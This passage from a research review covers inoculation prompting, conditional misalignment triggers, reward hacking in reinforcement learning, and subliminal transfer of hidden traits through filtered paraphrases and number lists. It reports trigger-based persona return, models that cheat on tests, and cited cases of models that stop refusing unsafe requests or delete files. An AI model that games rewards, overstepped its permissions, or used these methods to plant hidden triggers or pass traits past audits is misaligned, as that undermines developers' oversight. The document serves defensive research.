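One of their experiments shows that the instruction's meaning matters. They first taught a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice instruction, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made it answer in German as Bob too. The Alice instruction kept the German training from changing Bob's language only when the model had already learned to associate Alice with German.

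A rival explanation is that the model ties what it learns to the instruction, regardless of what the instruction means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by repeating seven earlier experiments with added irrelevant prompts about honey or the planet Venus. These prompts suppressed some traits, occasionally as much as inoculation did. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait as well. In several cases, emergent misalignment looked weaker just because training and testing used different neutral prompts.

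Riché and Warncke also tried replacing the fixed instruction with many rewordings. This usually restored the wanted trait but often brought back the unwanted one. Varied wording helps a model learn facts it can use in other contexts, and here it seems to help a bad disposition carry over too. They ran each condition only once, and in the Spanish-and-capitals experiment irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits. They conclude that inoculation has a real effect of its own when it works well, but that some reported results overstate it.

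Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found stronger evidence that an instruction's meaning matters. They trained Qwen2.5 on cruel and manipulative answers, which raised its score for evil behaviour to about 92 out of 100. When they added one of three inoculation instructions, chosen at random, to each example, the score rose only to about 32. Random sentences and neutral instructions barely helped, leaving 97 and 95 per cent of the score reached without any added text. Instructions to flatter the user left 66 per cent on average, but results varied widely.

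Inoculation lowered the loss on the evil examples, as the surprise explanation predicts. It also reduced how strongly training pushed the model's internal state in an "evil" direction, which the researchers had found by comparing the model's activity on evil and harmless answers. On a scale where 1 means exactly that direction, the average push was 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with inoculation. However, inoculation still worked when they removed this part of the training signal, so the weaker push can't be the whole explanation.

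The prompt's fixed wording also contributes to the protection. In a test on flattery, a single instruction kept the average score to 5.6, compared with 41.1 for a set of three instructions and 94.1 without protection. Changing the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) at test time also removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation. The experiments support both explanations. An instruction usually has to describe the trait to protect reliably, but some of the protection comes from the difference between the training prompt and the test prompt.

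Inoculation does little for a model that already has the trait. When Grant and colleagues continued training a model that was already evil on evil examples, three instructions lowered its score by less than a point relative to undefended training. Adding an "evil" direction to the model's internal state during training and removing it afterwards lowered the score by 61 points.

### Traits that return

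If a model learns to associate a trait with an instruction, similar prompts may bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with each request explaining that the code was for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Earlier research had found no emergent misalignment in models trained this way, and Dubiński and colleagues also found none when they asked ordinary questions. But when the questions mentioned preparing class materials, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, hardly showed the effect.

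The prompt that brings a trait back can sound harmless or even mean the opposite of the training instruction. Another experiment's training data included 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the answer format of those examples. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them then called themselves Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers, but putting the instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100 per cent in the nine they then tested. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero to 90 per cent across models. Inoculating with a differently worded instruction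 left a much narrower trigger.

Diluting bad examples causes a similar problem. After fine-tuning on a dataset of helpful conversations mixed with 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o passed the standard test almost perfectly. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A developer who tests only ordinary questions could therefore miss the effect of a few bad examples in a large dataset, whether or not the training used inoculation.

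The danger seems smaller when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When they restored the exact inoculation instruction, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. After the model trained on its own answers, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in this way from training on its own answers.

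Even completely suppressing a bad trait may not be enough. A model that stops flattering a user who has made a mistake still needs to give the right answer, and *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false answer on a rebuilt version of the greatest-common-divisor task.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an instruction to cheat can also make it cheat more often and be rewarded for it.

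Studies disagree on how well inoculation prevents cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every answer when the training prompt hinted at it, and almost stopped when researchers removed the hint. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found much weaker protection on programming tasks. Without inoculation, the model cheated 49.8 per cent of the time under its training prompt. With inoculation, it cheated 23 to 45 per cent of the time across four test prompts, with wide margins of error. The two studies used different tasks and instructions, so they don't establish how well inoculation works in general.

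Inoculation may still be useful if the model keeps cheating, because it can stop the cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny prevented broader misalignment this way after planted beliefs about cheating had failed. One of their instructions listed sample cheats, asked the model to use them at every opportunity to help expose weak tests, and described this as aligned behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

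### Adding a few clean examples

If every training example carries the inoculation instruction, the model gets no training in how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting. The method selects a small set of examples that show only the wanted trait and puts varied prompts before them, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and instructions not to show the bad trait. All other examples get the inoculation instruction.

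The organ-repair firm might find a few dozen emails whose writers admit a fault, as Odile Marrenby did. It would train the model on these repeatedly under many different prompts and inoculate the other emails.

In the main tests, clean examples made up 5 per cent of the data, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25 per cent. Across six combinations of model and traits, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation instruction attached helped less, so the improvement came partly from the varied prompts.

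Mistaking a bad example for a clean one made the unwanted trait leak much more, while inoculating a clean example did little harm. The firm should therefore inoculate any email it is unsure about.

A user can still make the model show the unwanted trait by asking for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation instruction with good ones. The trait then appeared under that instruction roughly in proportion to the bad answers that remained. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way with and without a cue, also reduces the misalignment that the instruction can trigger.

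### Labels that users can't type

Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that no user can type. A meaningless token wouldn't work well, so they first gave it a meaning by training only its embedding on about a thousand pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but only one had the bad trait. They then fine-tuned the model using the token to label the bad examples, added clean examples as in the stratified method, and removed the token before release.

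They tested this on reckless advice about extreme sports, where the wanted trait was giving historical background. When they typed the English instruction and close variants of it, 32 per cent of answers from a Qwen model with stratified inoculation were misaligned, against 0.1 per cent from the model trained with the new token. Without such a prompt, both models gave similar amounts of reckless advice. The method failed on harassment and on agreement with wrong answers, and an OLMo model lost part of the wanted trait. Automated searches for unusual prompts also brought back some reckless advice in two of the three models.

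O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to teach a model the meaning of a token before fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the prompt. In normal use, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without the method, and misalignment on other tests fell from 41 to 17 per cent. Ordinary inoculation, which needs no extra documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning could still bring the behaviour back, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

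Africa and Holmes also compared their token with a method that stores what the model learns from bad examples in separate parameters, then deletes those parameters. Models gave reckless advice less often with this method than with the token, but the deletion could also remove useful learning. For example, on the sports task, a Gemma model gave historical background in 13 per cent of answers after deletion, compared with 89 per cent with the token.

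The token keeps more because it hides the bad trait without deleting it. When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the reckless advice returned. Depending on the text that comes before them in the training examples, the same reckless answers can therefore teach a model to be reckless in general, when a user asks, or mainly in response to a token that only the developer has.

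## Traits passed on by the model that does the rewriting

A language model can pick up another model's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. This is a problem for rewritten data because an accurate, unobjectionable paraphrase can still change the dispositions of the model trained on it.

In one experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell a model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the system prompt. Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that the copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Misaligned models also passed on their misalignment through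 numbers.

Traits pass most consistently between models derived from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Cloud and colleagues sometimes saw this happen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not between models from different families.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases can carry a trait in the same way. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. They then had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each sentence about 15 times, using a system prompt to tell it to love a particular animal and think about it all the time. In the request itself, they told the model to paraphrase faithfully and included the line "You are a lens, not a filter". As a control, GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased the same sentences without the system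 prompt.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning, from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed refusals, comments added to the paraphrases, and any paraphrase with a word linked to the animal. For dolphins, these words included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". When GPT-5-mini rescored a sample, it rejected only about 2 per cent of the paraphrases that had passed.

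They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, going through them ten times. They asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences hostile to the animal, one of which called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the model named the animal than a copy trained on the control paraphrases did, in percentage points.

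| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The dolphin-loving model softened a few of the insults. For example, it turned a sentence about taking money away from dolphins into one about redirecting funds towards them. But the second judge and a manual check found only seven such cases among roughly 2,200 accepted paraphrases, which is probably too few to explain the effect.

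The hostile sentences were a weak test of whether the hidden preference could overcome opposing training, because insults to dolphins evidently didn't reduce the model's preference for them. The control paraphrases were hostile too, yet the model trained on them named dolphins 34.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent before training, a difference that could be chance. Gisler and colleagues suggest that a task in which the model expresses opinions might oppose the hidden preference more strongly.

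They also acknowledge that some difference in meaning could have gone undetected, since no people rated the paraphrases. When paraphrasing unrelated sentences, the dolphin lover used "enjoy" eight times and the control used it once. That might reflect a warmer tone, but among thousands of words, some differences of this size are bound to occur by chance.

### A direction inside the model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how meaningless data can carry a trait. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour in a particular way when researchers add it to the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token). The "evil" direction in the inoculation experiments is one example. The paper argues that a system prompt such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding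 a steering vector, and that a model trained on text generated under that prompt learns a similar vector.

They calculated two vectors:

v_prompt = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_trained = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request for numbers, and h and h′ give the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. During training on numbers written under a cat-loving prompt, the shift in the model's activations became steadily more similar to v_prompt. In a model trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

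To test whether the vectors cause the effect, Blank and colleagues added or removed each one:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Write the numbers with v_prompt added and no trait prompt | The trained model still acquired the preference |
| Keep the trait prompt but remove v_prompt while writing the numbers | Nearly all of the effect disappeared |
| Add v_trained to the original model, with no fine-tuning | The preference rose significantly |
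| Undo the fine-tuned model's shift along v_trained | More than half of the trait's effect disappeared |

The first and third tests show that each vector is largely sufficient to produce the effect, and the other tests show that it is largely necessary. Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vectors account for the whole effect.

In this account, a vector that makes a model favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in meaningless ways specific to that model. Learning the vector helps the trained model predict those numbers, so it also acquires the preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the parameters of both models strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, which supports the idea that the signal depends on arbitrary details of the parameters.

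The account also explains why a shared starting point matters. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vectors helped it predict numbers written by the same model, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. The account may also explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding v_prompt to Qwen never made it name the animal, and training on the numbers didn't pass on the preference. The weak results for owls, elephants and wolves in the paraphrase experiment could have the same cause, but outsiders can't inspect GPT-4.1 nano's activations to check.

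Blank and colleagues repeated their tests with paraphrases. They prompted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to love tigers and had it reword Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. A fresh copy of Llama trained on the filtered paraphrases came to prefer tigers. A single vector was again largely sufficient and necessary for this effect, so paraphrases appear to carry traits in much the same way as numbers do.

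### Related traits move together

A trained model may acquire something close to the rewriting model's trait instead of the trait itself. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, published in October 2026, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave models a favourite colour, city or animal, with 30 options of each kind. They trained copies on the models' numbers, code or other unrelated output. For every favourite z, they then measured the change in the probability of every possible answer z′:

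SL(z, z′) = average of log[p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)].

Training on the output of a model that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than "emerald". In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the original favourite. In 56.4 per cent, an answer from the same group gained more, such as another shade of red or a city in the same region.

These figures are relative gains, and an unlikely answer can gain a lot and still be unlikely. However, Zhao and Zhong report that the pattern also held when they compared final probabilities.

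The probabilities of related answers tended to rise together early in training and then diverge. When the rewriting model had a preference for vermilion, four shades of red had gained similar amounts by step 50. By the end, "red" had gained 10.89 in log-probability over a control, "scarlet" 6.21 and "vermilion" only 0.16. A developer who tested the trained model only for a preference for vermilion would find almost no sign of the trait.

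### Which pipelines are at risk

Subliminal learning usually requires the two models to share a starting point. Most large projects that rephrase web pages don't meet this condition, because they train a new model from random parameters on text written by a finished model, often from another developer. The risk is greater when a developer continues training a model on its own rewrites, as Lin et al. and Han et al. did in some of their experiments on teaching facts. Even then, the rewriting model must have a trait that the trained model lacks, which could come from an unusual system prompt or earlier fine-tuning.

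The evidence on transfer between model families is mixed. In the blog post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers prompted the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to answer ordinary questions with a hidden fondness for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that a keyword filter or an AI judge linked to the target, but Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it.

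But those answers were not paraphrases of a fixed text, and they kept faint associations with the target. The pro-New York answers recommended public transport as a remedy for climate change, and the pro-Stalin ones often used the phrase "forging ahead". Any model can learn from such associations, so this may be a different effect from the one in number lists. Some of the trained models also favoured Lenin instead of Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy instead of Catholicism.

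Sharing starting parameters may not be enough for a trait to pass between models either. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes a small experiment with five models that had the same design but different random starting parameters. A tendency to talk about entertainment passed most readily between two of the five, and it did not pass clearly more readily between models with the same starting parameters. The experiment covered only one trait and used pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of paraphrases.

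Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Most experiments use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that full training also produces the effect but needs more data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a model that preferred cats, a fully trained model named cats 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a model with the smallest add-on. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly.

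Gisler and colleagues made ten passes over their data, and their model saw some version of each source sentence about 100 times, far more than in the large web-rewriting projects. This is less reassuring than it might seem, because more repetition doesn't always pass on more of a trait. Feng and colleagues used each of their 500,000 lists once. When they instead repeated 10,000 lists 40 times, models with larger add-ons acquired less of the preference than they did from two passes over 25,800 lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset favours learning what the examples share over memorizing each one, much as varied wording seems to do with facts. A large, varied set of paraphrases could therefore also be better at passing on a hidden trait, although Feng and colleagues tested number lists, not paraphrases.

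Gisler and colleagues tested only a fondness for animals, which would do little harm in a real assistant. Harmful traits can spread through other kinds of data. Cloud and colleagues found this with misalignment, and *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* cites experiments in which models stopped refusing unsafe requests or became more likely to delete files. The post also warns that researchers may focus on the traits that transfer and neglect those that don't, which would make the danger look greater than it is.

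### Checking the rewriting model

Filtering the text is a weak defence, because the paraphrases that passed on a love of dolphins had already been through a strict filter. Gisler and colleagues propose recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. The record would need to include the system prompt as well as the model's name, and the tests would need to run the model under the same prompt, because the prompt was the only source of the trait in their experiment.

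A developer could also use the record to check whether the rewriting model and the trained model are closely related and, if they are, switch to a rewriting model from another family. Switching should weaken any signal that depends on shared parameters, but it wouldn't remove associations that any model can learn.

Tests can miss a trait if they use the wrong prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called Qwen ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9 per cent of Qwen's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, but only 0.9 per cent did under its usual prompt, fewer than before training. Developers therefore have to test under several prompts, including the one used in training, as they do for traits that return after inoculation.

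Feng and colleagues add that an audit should consider how a developer will train on the data, because the same text can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. A developer could adapt Gisler and colleagues' control by using the intended method to train one copy of the model on paraphrases written under the planned prompt and another on paraphrases written under a neutral prompt. The developer could then compare the copies on a broad set of questions, not just those about a suspected trait. If the concern is the rewriting model's earlier fine-tuning, the control paraphrases should come from a version of that model without that fine-tuning.
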